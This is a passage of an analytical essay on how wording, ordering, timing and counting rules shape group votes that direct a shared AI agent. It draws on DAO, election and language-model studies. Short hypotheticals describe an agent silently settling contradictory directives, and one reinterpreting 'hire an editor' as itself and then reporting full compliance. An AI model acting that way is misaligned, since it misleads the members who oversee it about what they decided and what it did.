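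The loop can also exclude minority tastes without any mistake. Botto uses several image generators, and a new one starts with 15% of the ballot. Each week, the generators' shares of the new images change in proportion to the votes they receive. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole ballot changes each week, members see random pairs, and images from the new generator win 40% of their contests with images from the others. The new generator's share then falls to about 12% after one week and below 5% after six, at which point Botto's rules allow it to be removed. Members would then see none of its images, although they had preferred them in two out of five contests. A generator as popular as the others would stay at 15%, because it can't win many votes with few images on display.

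Members can change the process by voting against images they dislike, proposing to add or remove a generator, and reconsidering the 5% threshold. For each period, they also choose one of ten themes proposed by the software or decide to have none. One person, Mario Klingemann, works on the AI part of the code and adjusts how it uses the votes. Since July 2024, Klingemann has also been able to add generators without asking members first, provided the generators meet certain conditions.

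Large token holders have less control over the filter than over the weekly winner. Voting points decide which image Botto sells, but the filter's training gives more weight to the number of different voters. In the documentation's example, 500 votes from 500 people count for more than 2,000 votes from one person. An operator could use the same method to stop a few heavy users from deciding which directives a model drafts for everyone else.

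The taste model does not protect a particular option, so it has no blocked zone like the operator's in the spending example. An operator could create one by lowering the scores of options that would cost it money. Members would still see a full ballot of appealing choices and could not tell from it that the scores had been changed.

A filter for directives might block some options even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the neighbours' agent shortlists directives by using past votes to predict how the neighbours would vote. The neighbours have never voted on moving to a cheaper operator, so the model has little basis for predicting that they would support it. If the model ranks that directive too low for the ballot, the neighbours can't correct the prediction by voting.

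## The wording, order and timing of the ballot

Suppose the proposal to move to a cheaper operator reaches the ballot after all. The current operator still writes the description, orders the options and picks the day of the vote. It could call the proposal "Save €40 a month on the building's agent" or "Give up the current agent and its three years of records". Both might be true descriptions of what the neighbours are voting on.

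Voters often don't know what each option on a ballot means for them. The agenda-setter models so far assume that they do, so wording would make no difference in those models. The largest study of how presentation relates to votes comes from DAOs, but the most reliable evidence comes from elections in which the order of names was set by lottery.

### 127,281 proposals on Snapshot

Snapshot is a platform where DAOs hold votes. A proposal's author writes the options, sets their order and can vote like any other member. By default, everyone can see who the author is, how each member has voted and the running total.

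*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analyses 127,281 Snapshot proposals and about 51 million votes from October 2020 to November 2023. It examines how an option's share of the voting power varies with its place in the list, whether it approves the proposal, and whether the proposal's author voted for it.

These features tend to coincide. The option at the top of the list gets 70% of the voting power on average, but it is also the author's choice in 73% of the cases where the author's vote is known. To separate the features, the researchers fitted a fractional logit model, which suits outcomes that are shares of a whole:

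expected share = Λ(b₁ × author's choice + b₂ × approves + b₃ × position + b₄ × position² + controls)

Here Λ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%. The controls include the number of options, the length of their text and the voting system. Each DAO also has its own constant, so lasting differences between DAOs don't distort the comparison. Because the coefficients (b₁ to b₄) are not in percentage points, the researchers used the fitted model to predict each option's share with and without a feature, and averaged the differences.

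| Feature of the option | All single-choice proposals | Only proposals with at least two votes | Largest financial DAOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 points | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 | 32.5 | 45.1 |
| It comes first rather than second | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11.2 |

Proposals that hardly anyone voted on inflate the author's 58.8-point advantage. If a proposal's author casts the only vote, the author's option gets 100%. About a quarter of the options in the main sample belong to proposals with fewer than two votes. Excluding them reduces the advantage to 39.7 points, but the remaining sample still includes proposals with only two or three votes.

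In the DAOs behind the largest financial services on the Ethereum blockchain, the author's advantage is between 27 and 33 points, depending on how many of these DAOs the sample includes. These estimates are imprecise, and the effect of first place could easily be zero. They also depend on how the model treats position. If it compares the first option with all the others instead of with the second, first place is worth 46 points in these DAOs, approval is worth 19, and the author's advantage falls to 21. Options that express approval probably come first so often that the model can hardly separate the effects of approval and position. In the main sample, the same change raises the value of first place to 19.7 points but leaves the author's advantage at 56.2.

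### Why members side with the author

Part of the author's advantage comes from the author's own votes. If an option wins by 60 tokens to 40, and 20 of the 60 belong to the author, the vote would be a tie without them. Balietti and colleagues subtracted the author's votes on proposals where both the author and other members had voted. The author's advantage fell from 45.6 points to 29.7, so about two thirds of it came from other people's votes. The pattern isn't due to a few large token holders, because the main estimate hardly changes (to 57.6 points) when every member's vote counts equally.

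The remaining 29.7 points are an association and don't show that authors changed anyone's mind. Suppose the building's boiler breaks and Dana proposes that the agent book a repair. Eli and Farah vote yes with her because they want heating, so her option gets all the votes even though she persuaded no one. Authors generally propose what they expect to pass. Many DAOs also discuss drafts in a forum first, and authors can revise or abandon those that meet resistance. Such discussion is typical of large DAOs, which may be why approving options do especially well there.

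Members may also copy the vote of an author who knows more than they do, which is reasonable if they haven't read a technical proposal themselves. If they do, the author's advantage should be smaller in the largest DAOs, where members have more at stake and so more reason to read proposals. The study found this pattern, but it could also arise if authors in large DAOs hold a smaller share of the tokens.

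Deferring to the ballot's author is harmless only while the author wants what the members want. Neighbours who are used to following their operator's advice on repairs may also follow it on whether to replace the operator.

Another explanation, that authors wait to see which option is winning and then vote for it, is unlikely given the timing of the votes. The author voted first on 54% of the 24,191 proposals with at least ten voters. An early vote that everyone can see might lead people to vote the same way, or the author might already know from the forum how others will vote.

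Position seems to matter mostly for the option the author chose. Excluding the author's own votes, that option has an advantage of 42.4 points when listed first and 17.6 points when listed lower. However, authors decide the order, so they may put an option first because it is already popular. Balietti and colleagues suggest randomising the order and hiding the running tally, which would also help researchers tell these explanations apart.

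### When a lottery sets the order

California has randomised the order of candidates since 1975. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet from a lottery container, and the names on the ballot follow that order. For statewide offices, the top name then moves to the bottom in each successive district, through 80 districts.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the ballot-order lottery to study 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, being listed first had no detectable effect on major-party candidates' vote shares. In primaries, where party labels can't help voters choose, it raised their shares by one to three percentage points and might have changed the winner in up to 12% of those races.

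Earlier research had found much larger effects, such as George W. Bush gaining 9.5 points in California in 2000 from being listed first rather than last. Ho and Imai attribute such results partly to multiple testing, since some candidates will show a large effect by chance if researchers test enough of them separately.

Being listed first on the ballot matters more in local elections. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, examined 7,846 races for city councils and for school and college boards in California. Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance. Candidates listed first therefore win about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise lose.

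*Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), which used data on more than 29,000 local elections, found that the benefit of being listed first also depends on the candidate. First place raised the chance of winning by just under 2.5 percentage points for white men and by almost nine for non-white women. The researchers think it draws attention to people whom voters would otherwise overlook. In Texas, each county randomises the order. Darren Grant, in a paper quoted by Gelman (2018), found that moving from last to first there raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points in obscure primary races but by little in prominent ones.

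Being listed first can't help a candidate only because voters read down the list and stop at the first acceptable name, though this is a common explanation. Meredith and Salant tested it in elections with several winners. A voter who may choose two candidates still has a vote left on reaching the second name, so the first two candidates should do equally well, but the second did clearly worse.

The results are different when each question has its own yes-or-no vote. In 2012, allies of California's governor, Jerry Brown, changed the law so that his tax proposal would appear first among 11 propositions, but they may have gained nothing by it. Matsusaka (2016), in *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections*, studied 240 propositions in Texas, where a lottery decides their order, and found a correlation of −0.01 between position and approval. Tired voters may choose a candidate near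 the top of a list without reading the rest, but fatigue gives them no obvious reason to switch from yes to no on later propositions.

Matsusaka found lower approval on longer ballots, but ballot length was not assigned by lottery, so other causes could explain the result. An operator that disliked a proposal might therefore gain more by adding twenty others to the ballot than by putting it last.

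The order of the options probably matters most when members choose an agent's directive from a long list of unfamiliar proposals. Even then, the Californian vote shares suggest an effect of a few percentage points, enough to decide a close vote but not to pass an unpopular directive. The effect in a DAO could be larger or smaller, because proposal authors on Snapshot don't choose the order by lottery.

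### The same question in other words

Wording can move more votes than order. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues asked survey respondents about five policies on the rights of minority groups, using randomly assigned ballot wordings that appealed more or less to people's preference for the status quo. The wording changed support by five to eight percentage points and affected the least informed respondents most.

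In Pennsylvania, an experiment by the Franklin & Marshall College Poll found an even larger gap. When respondents read the state's official wording of a ballot question, 31% chose yes, compared with 42% of those who read a version in everyday language. If legal language had a similar effect on an agent's members, the operator could get a directive rejected without writing anything false.

Voters are easier to sway if they don't know the default. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot Initiatives* describes an experiment on a Pennsylvania measure about the retirement age of judges. People who knew the current age seem to have understood the question differently from those who didn't. The measure passed by 51% to 49%, a narrower margin than the experiment had suggested. The pollsters think news coverage of a dispute over the wording had taught voters what they were being asked. A small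 association has no news coverage to inform its members, though one well-informed member might be enough.

Official control over wording was also at issue in California in 2026, with Proposition 39, which would have required voters to show identification. According to *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, the state's attorney general replaced a title about establishing "additional voter identification" requirements with one that began "Prohibits citizens from voting unless". The measure's supporters sued, lost and appealed. Voters rejected the measure in November, according to a projection by CBS News (2026). They might have done so under either title, so the case shows who controlled the wording but not whether the wording changed the result.

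Combining several changes in one question can lose votes. *All or Nothing* reports a survey experiment on real ballot measures from 2022, in which the parts that people disliked disproportionately influenced their view of the whole. The effect was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue. In theory, an operator can manipulate more choices by combining issues in one proposal, but if members give extra weight to whatever they dislike, it would have to offer them more in return.

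### Summaries written by a model

If an AI model describes the options, whoever instructs the model can slant the descriptions, and can easily do so for thousands of ballots. To test how much a slanted summary influences attitudes, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health issues. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary.

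Summaries of harms and summaries of benefits each moved people's attitudes in the intended direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies, which is closer to a vote, fell by 0.23 standard deviations after a summary of harms but rose by only 0.04 after a summary of benefits, too little to distinguish from no effect. As a rough guide, if support follows a bell curve and half of a group would vote yes, a drop of 0.23 standard deviations would reduce the yes vote to about 41%.

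This suggests that an operator could more easily use a summary to defeat a proposal than to pass one, which *All or Nothing* also gives reason to expect. But the difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no detectable effect on policy support.

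Xu and colleagues measured opinions about search topics, not votes. Members who debate a directive for a week hear other views, which should weaken the effect of a summary. But people who trusted AI more were more susceptible in several comparisons, and a group that has handed its accounts to an agent may trust AI more than most.

A model can also slant a summary without being told to. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* reports a study in which models summarising product reviews changed the tone in about 26% of cases, usually making it more positive, and gave too much weight to the opening lines in about 10%. If a model summarised proposals in the same way, a neighbour who put the benefits first and the cost last would have an advantage.

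AI descriptions can also bring votes closer to what people want. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 elections. Some used an AI voter guide that drew on nonpartisan data, while others used whatever source they preferred. Those who used the guide chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences. An operator with no stake in the result could offer its members a similar guide.

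Better writing alone may achieve little. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after a platform gave its users an AI writing tool. Raters found the later petitions better written and more persuasive, but the petitions' outcomes did not change, possibly because every petitioner got the same tool and so nobody gained an advantage. That explanation would not apply to an operator that alone writes the ballot, because it has no competitors.

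### A vote in Christmas week

Whoever picks the date of a vote can influence who takes part and how much they know when they vote. In December 2025, the timing of a vote caused a bitter dispute in the DAO that governs Aave, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency.

Ernesto Boado, a former chief technology officer of Aave Labs, proposed that token holders take control of Aave's brand, including its website addresses, social media accounts and naming rights. Aave Labs held many of these assets and would have had to hand them over. After five days of discussion, the company put the proposal to a vote on Snapshot under Boado's name without asking him. DL News' *Aave Labs critics decry holiday vote on brand control* reported that voting would end on Christmas Day. Token holders rejected the proposal.

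Boado wrote in the forum thread *[ARFC] $AAVE token alignment. Phase 1* that he would never have approved the vote, because members were still suggesting changes he might have included. He urged people to abstain to avoid giving the vote legitimacy. Marc Zeller, whose organisation was one of the DAO's largest delegates (representatives who vote with other people's tokens), objected that large investors find it hard to coordinate during the holidays. He also pointed out that Snapshot counts the tokens members hold when someone creates the vote. Aave's official channels publicised the debate only after that moment, too late for members to move tokens out of an exchange and vote with them. Another complaint in the thread was that Boado had asked for a vote on the blockchain itself, where turnout had been higher in the past.

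Aave Labs replied that it had followed the rules. In The Block's *'A hostile takeover attempt'* (2025), a spokesperson said the DAO's procedure, which Zeller's own organisation had published, required at least five days of comment but not the author's permission. The company denied acting in bad faith, said that "DeFi is 24/7", and argued that a longer debate would harm the brand. It also accused some critics of trying to rewrite the rules because they lacked the votes to win. One token holder in the forum agreed that the vote was not a surprise, since the crypto press had covered the dispute widely.

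The two sides largely agree about what happened. The rules set a minimum period for discussion but let someone other than the author end it, so Aave Labs could comply with them and still choose the date. The company benefited from the default and called the vote itself before the proposal's author thought the proposal was ready, whereas a gatekeeper protects the default by preventing a vote.

The result doesn't show whether the date mattered, because many token holders may have opposed the transfer regardless of the date. Boado's call to abstain also discouraged supporters of the idea from voting for it, and The Block quotes Aave Labs as arguing that abstentions raise the threshold for passing a proposal.

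A holiday could affect the result more in a DAO like Aave's than in an election with millions of voters. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, found that between 2020 and 2022 an average of about 122 voters took part in each Aave vote, using 3.2% of all tokens. In almost every vote, the three or four largest voters together could have decided the result. If participation was similar in 2025, the outcome could have depended on whether a few large holders were available to vote that week.

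## Choosing the counting rule and reconciling the results

Even if the options, wording and date of a vote are all fair, the result can depend on the rule for counting the ballots. The building next door to Dana, Eli and Farah has its own agent and surplus, and its nine members rank the same three options.

| Members | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | A (roof) | C (refund) | B (reserve) |
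| Three | B (reserve) | C (refund) | A (roof) |
| Two | C (refund) | B (reserve) | A (roof) |

Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins, so the agent repairs the roof, which has four of the nine votes. A runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, here the refund, and holds a second vote between the other two. The refund's two supporters switch to the reserve fund, which wins by five votes to four. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The refund wins with 11 points, against 8 each for the roof and the reserve fund. It is also the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others head to head, the roof by five votes to four and the reserve fund by six to three.

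An operator that sees these rankings before choosing the rule can therefore pick any of the three options. Letting members vote on the rule doesn't help if they can predict which option each rule would select. They would rank the rules just as they rank the options, so four would put plurality voting first, three a runoff and two the Borda count. Whichever of these rules is used to count that vote would then win it. Members have less reason to rank the rules this way if they agree on one before they know the options.

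### Why no rule settles the matter

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule for combining rankings could meet a few modest requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out in roughly these terms:

- The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
- It always produces a group ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
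- If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five requirements when there are at least three options and more than one voter. Majority voting on two options at a time can produce a cycle. Plurality voting, runoffs and the Borda count avoid cycles, but they let a third option affect how the group ranks the other two.

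An agenda setter can exploit this. If the nine members choose only between the roof and the reserve fund, the reserve fund wins five votes to four. If the operator adds the refund and uses plurality voting, the roof wins, even though no member has changed their preference between the roof and the reserve fund.

The Borda count has a similar weakness. Suppose the operator wants the reserve fund to win and adds two slightly worse versions of it, one with a small fee and one with a larger fee. Every member ranks these just below the original. With five options, a first place is worth four points, and the reserve fund now beats the refund by 26 points to 23. The additions widen the gap between the two only on the three ballots that rank the reserve fund above the refund, because there they fall between them.

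According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some follow the political scientist William Riker in concluding from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Others reply that nobody should expect a voting rule to meet all of Arrow's conditions, which Arrow himself called value judgments. The theorem doesn't make every result equally arbitrary. The nine members have a good argument for the refund, which beats each alternative, and a poor one for the roof, which five of them like least. But with some other rankings, such as the three neighbours' cycle, no option has such a good claim.

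Arrow's framework uses only rankings. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add up different people's satisfaction. A group can avoid his impossibility result if its members rate the options and mean the same thing by the same score, but the group still has to decide how to combine the ratings.

### When a language model picks the rule

Suppose two people ask a model to choose something for both of them. They rate one option 1 and 9 out of 10, and another 4 and 4. The first option has the higher total, but the second is better for whichever person is worse off. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what language models do with such conflicts and whether it matters who has the authority to choose the rule for combining the ratings.

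Du gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 2,000 sets of ratings, each covering two users and five options. Half of the sets were randomly generated, and half came from real people's film ratings. In 1,200 of the sets, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that best protected the worse-off user. Each model received each set with three instructions, which produced 18,000 responses.

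When the prompt did not mention who should choose the rule, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of the conflicts. When the prompt left this choice to the users and instructed the models to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different options, the models picked one in only 1 of 3,600 responses. They nearly always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to decide. When the prompt instructed the models to choose a reasonable approach themselves, they always picked an option.

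The models differed widely in how often they chose the option with the highest total, as the table shows. When they didn't choose it, they nearly always chose the option that protected the worse-off user.

| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, told to choose | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
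| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Switching models could therefore change which members get their way, as in the multi-user tests by Yang and colleagues. When Du named the rule, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials, so their differences didn't come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

When Du gave the same model the same prompt again, GPT changed its pick in 8% of cases, Qwen in 10% and Claude in about 20%. An operator who disliked an answer could therefore run the model again and keep whichever answer they preferred.

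The prompts that told the models to choose also asked for a brief explanation, which may account for part of the difference between the columns. The study also covers only pairs of users who gave films numerical ratings, and those users were not trying to agree on a film. The study is still good evidence that a model will usually choose a rule without mentioning the choice unless someone tells it otherwise. Bachmann and colleagues similarly observe that in AI development generally, people's preferences are usually combined implicitly or not at all.

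### Directives that contradict each other

A group can also settle on a counting rule, count every vote correctly and still give its agent contradictory directives. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah's agent produces a newsletter for their street. They vote on whether to publish it weekly, whether a weekly newsletter requires an editor, and whether to hire an editor.

| Voter | Publish weekly? | If we publish weekly, hire an editor? | Hire an editor? |
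|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eli | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each neighbour's answers are consistent. Eli wants a weekly newsletter without an editor, while Farah thinks a weekly newsletter would need an editor and wants neither. But majorities vote for the agent to publish weekly, to hire an editor if it does so, and not to hire an editor.

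Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker accepts a different two of these conditions, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. Yet each condition has majority support. An agent that took the three majority results and drew the conclusion itself would give up the pay rise, even though all three workers oppose doing so.

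A budget can cause the same trouble. Suppose the neighbours can afford two repairs and vote separately on three. If each of them approves a different pair, all three repairs pass and the agent has to drop one. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) shows that if an odd number of people vote consistently on yes-or-no questions, the majority results can conflict only when a constraint ties at least three questions together and cannot be broken down into constraints on pairs. If the results on just two questions conflicted, at least one voter would have been in both majorities and so would have voted inconsistently. This holds only if the same people vote on both questions, so an online group whose turnout changes from week to week could pass two directives that directly contradict each other.

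Directives that set amounts can conflict too. Suppose the neighbours want the agent to hire a gardener, and the agent takes the middle figure for each of three questions.

| Voter | Hours a year | Hourly rate | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50 | €20 | €1,000 |
| Eli | 20 | €40 | €800 |
| Farah | 40 | €30 | €1,200 |
| Middle figure | 40 | €30 | €1,000 |

Forty hours at €30 cost €1,200, which is €200 over the budget. The agent can overspend, buy about 33 hours or look for someone who charges €25. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives a similar example with economic forecasts and shows that averages can produce the same kind of conflict.

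### Letting earlier votes bind later ones

The neighbours could prevent a contradiction by deciding one question at a time and treating each decision as binding. If earlier decisions already imply an answer to the next question, the group accepts that answer whatever the majority thinks. This procedure, which List (2004) studies in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, always produces a consistent plan, but for the newsletter, the plan depends on which question comes last.

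| Last question | What the earlier votes decide | Resulting plan | Whose plan it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire an editor? | Publish weekly, which requires an editor | Weekly, with an editor | Dana's |
| Does a weekly newsletter require an editor? | Publish weekly and hire no editor | Weekly, without an editor | Eli's |
| Publish weekly? | Weekly would require an editor, and there won't be one | Not weekly, no editor | Farah's |

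Whoever sets the order of the questions can get the plan they want without adding an option or keeping one off the ballot, as they could with the roof, the reserve fund and the refund.

List proved that two voting orders can lead to opposite answers to a question exactly when the group's majority views, taken together, imply both answers. The working-paper version, List (2002), describes a government with three members. Each wants to increase two of three budgets, for education, health and defence. They agree that increasing all three would require higher taxes, which they all oppose. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the tax increase, approve more money for education and health, and then have to reject the defence increase. If they vote on taxes last, they approve all three budget increases and have to raise taxes against their unanimous wishes.

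The fixed order also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. One member of this government wants to spend more on both health and defence but cares most about defence. When the vote on taxes comes first, this member can vote against the health budget so that it fails and leaves room for defence. List shows that under majority voting, no single member can gain by voting insincerely if every order would lead to the same result.

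An agent that collects directives over several months needs a policy on which ones take priority. If earlier directives limit later ones, the operator can benefit from raising a question early. If the latest vote prevails, the agent may still have to decide which older directive to drop. For example, if the neighbours' latest vote is against hiring an editor, the agent could either stop publishing weekly or ignore the rule that a weekly newsletter needs an editor.

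Order can matter even when only one person is deciding. *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) applies List's model to framing effects, in which a person's choice changes with how the problem is presented. Gold and List treat the person as working through background propositions as well as the one to be decided. Order might similarly affect an agent with conflicting standing instructions, such as to keep members well informed and to spend as little as possible. This is only an analogy, because a language model doesn't necessarily treat the first instruction as binding, but the operator usually decides the order of the instructions.

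### Why a better voting rule doesn't remove the conflict

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. They consider rules that accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat all members equally and treat all questions alike. Treating questions alike means that each answer depends only on the votes on that question, and that the same pattern of votes always gives the same answer. No such rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions, even if there are only two questions and a third that asks whether both answers are yes.

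The newsletter example shows why. Two neighbours accept "publish weekly", two accept "if we publish weekly, hire an editor", and two accept "don't hire an editor". A rule that treats members and questions equally has to accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because rejecting the second means publishing weekly without an editor, while rejecting the first means not publishing weekly. Changing the number of votes needed to accept a statement doesn't help, because all three have the same support.

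Dietrich and List extend this kind of result to questions with many possible answers, such as the gardener's hours and pay. Every way to avoid the theorem's conclusion drops one of its requirements and usually leaves a decision to someone else.

One solution is to vote only on the basic questions and derive the rest. If the neighbours treat the basic questions as whether to publish weekly and whether a weekly newsletter needs an editor, the agent hires an editor. But Farah could argue that the basic questions are whether to hire an editor and whether a weekly newsletter needs one. List and Pettit acknowledge that people often disagree about which questions should come first, and Dietrich and List warn that there may be no clear answer when quantities are closely connected. For example, any two of the gardener's hours, rate and budget determine the third.

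A higher threshold can rule out contradictions if the group accepts that some questions will get no answer. With *k* questions, each directive would need support from more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the voters, which is more than two thirds for three questions and more than 90% for ten. None of the newsletter proposals would pass, and the agent would follow its default.

A group could also appoint someone to settle the contradictions. List and Pettit suggest that the group could limit this person's power to such cases and let members appeal to an independent body if enough of them objected. An agent that receives contradictory directives already has much the same power, but members usually have no right to appeal its decisions.

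### The choice left to the agent

The neighbours' agent will either publish a newsletter this week or not, and either hire an editor or not. Whatever it does will go against at least one majority result. The agent therefore makes the final choice itself, even if nobody intended to give it that power.

An operator can influence this choice without altering the ballot. An operator that earns a commission on hiring would prefer Dana's plan, and one that charges for each issue would want to avoid Farah's. A standing instruction such as "when directives conflict, favour regular communication" sounds harmless but rules out Farah's plan, and the neighbours could not detect this by checking the votes.

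Du's results suggest that a model would often make this choice without pointing it out, though Du tested conflicting ratings rather than contradictory votes. Yang and colleagues found errors when users' instructions clashed, so an agent might not always follow even a clear priority rule.

Vague directives leave the agent even more to decide. "Publish weekly" leaves open whether a one-paragraph email is enough. "Hire an editor" could mean a permanent employee or a freelancer for two hours a month. The agent might even count itself as the editor, since it can correct its own text. It could then publish every week without hiring anyone and report that it had followed all three directives. That might be a sensible compromise, but the neighbours disagreed about whether a weekly newsletter needs a person to check it, and the agent would have settled that question itself.

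Vagueness also makes contradictions harder to find. Software can compare two sums of money or two dates, but it can't easily tell whether "keep costs reasonable" conflicts with "use good materials". More precise directives leave less room for interpretation, but if the neighbours vote separately on the editor's hours, pay and duties, each linked question adds another chance for the answers to conflict. Voting on complete plans would prevent contradictions within a plan, but a vote among three or more plans can produce a majority cycle.

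The simplest way to narrow the agent's discretion is to name the counting rule and the order of priority before anyone votes. Du's models had no difficulty applying a rule once it was specified. A group could also give its agent a version of Du's instruction to consult the users whenever reasonable approaches lead to different actions.

This second measure may lead an agent to ask more often than its members would like. Under that instruction, when both users had the same favourite, Qwen still picked an option in 83% of cases, and GPT and Claude did so in nearly all. But when the users' favourites differed and both of Du's rules selected the same option, GPT picked it only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for Qwen and 65% for Claude. GPT's caution is defensible, since another reasonable rule might have chosen differently, but members who receive a question every day may stop answering. The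 agent also writes the question, so it decides which ways of resolving the conflict members see.

If the agent has to act before members can answer, it can at least tell them what it has overridden. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a system in which several language models deliberate. If they don't agree and the procedure forces a decision, the system attaches a minority report and the conditions for reopening the matter. The neighbours' agent could likewise report that it had hired an editor although two of them had voted against it, and state what would reopen the decision. The report would be most useful before the agent signed a contract, while the neighbours could still easily change the plan.

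## How often majority cycles occur in practice

An agenda setter who controls only the order of one-to-one votes can change the result only if there is a majority cycle. Critics of the theorems object that real groups nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so an agenda setter can seldom do this. The objection is strong for national elections, less so for small online polls, and weak for votes on how to divide something.

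### 253 elections and one cycle

In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) looked for cycles in 253 national elections in 59 countries. A ballot with a single cross doesn't show how the voter ranks the other parties, so they used post-election surveys in which more than 420,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with unrated parties last, and worked out which party in each pair a majority preferred.

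In the 212 parliamentary elections, no cycle prevented a party from beating all the others. One of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, had such a cycle.

A survey reaches only some of the voters, so a cycle could appear or disappear by chance. To check this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, allowing repeats, and counted again. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the 10,000 samples produced a cycle. Cycles also remained rare when they added random errors of up to about a tenth of the scale to every rating, and when they replaced missing ratings with the median instead of putting those parties last.

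The Peruvian cycle may not have been real either. About 74% of the new samples had no cycle. The cycle also disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella gave more weight to voter groups that the survey under-represented, and Alejandro Toledo then beat every other candidate in nearly 97% of the samples.

These voters' ratings of the parties reflected three dimensions of opinion in about half of the elections and two in another third. McKelvey's theorem doesn't predict a cycle here, because an election offers only a handful of parties with fixed positions. Ideology also mattered enough that voters seldom ranked a party last if it stood between two others.

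The 2017 Dutch election shows how this prevents cycles even when the majorities are narrow. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 votes, and the VVD beat the Greens by 8. If both results had gone the other way, the three parties would have formed a cycle. But only respondents who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last could have helped to reverse both, and there were just 50 of them.

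Earlier studies had found likely cycles in only two national elections, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016. A 2014 review still called the question unsettled, largely because reliable data were scarce. Barbaro and Kurella's study nearly settles it for national elections.

### More options and fewer voters

Groups that share an AI agent are usually much smaller than an electorate and may choose among more options. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) tests a new counting method on ranked ballots from elections and from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a poll. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2023) uses rankings from sports, music charts and statistical indicators. Its samples have 15 options and 30 "voters", where a voter might be one week's tennis rankings or one lap of a Formula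 1 race. The table compares figures from both papers with those from the national surveys.

| Data | Options (average) | Voters (average) | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| National election surveys | up to 9 | about 1,730 | 99.6% |
| US ranked-ballot elections | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
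| Sports, music and indicator rankings | 15 | 30 | 86% |
| Online polls | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner. The online polls are probably the closest match to a residents' association or an investment club, and more than a quarter of them had no option that beat all the others. Only some of these polls had cycles, because Todd and Volić also count a poll as having no winner when the leading option ties with another. Ties are common in small groups with an even number of voters. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, 86% of the samples had a clear winner, and another 8% had an option that tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to at least one other.

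Results varied widely around the 86% figure. When the voters' rankings were nearly identical, as successive weeks of a sports ranking often are, about 96% of samples had a Condorcet winner. When the voters were twelve indicators of the quality of life in different cities, only 37% did. The city figure comes from repeated samples of a single set of rankings, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are, but it shows that there can often be no Condorcet winner when each voter applies a different standard. If one member of a group judges directives by cost, another by privacy and a third by speed, their rankings may have as little in common as those of the city indicators.

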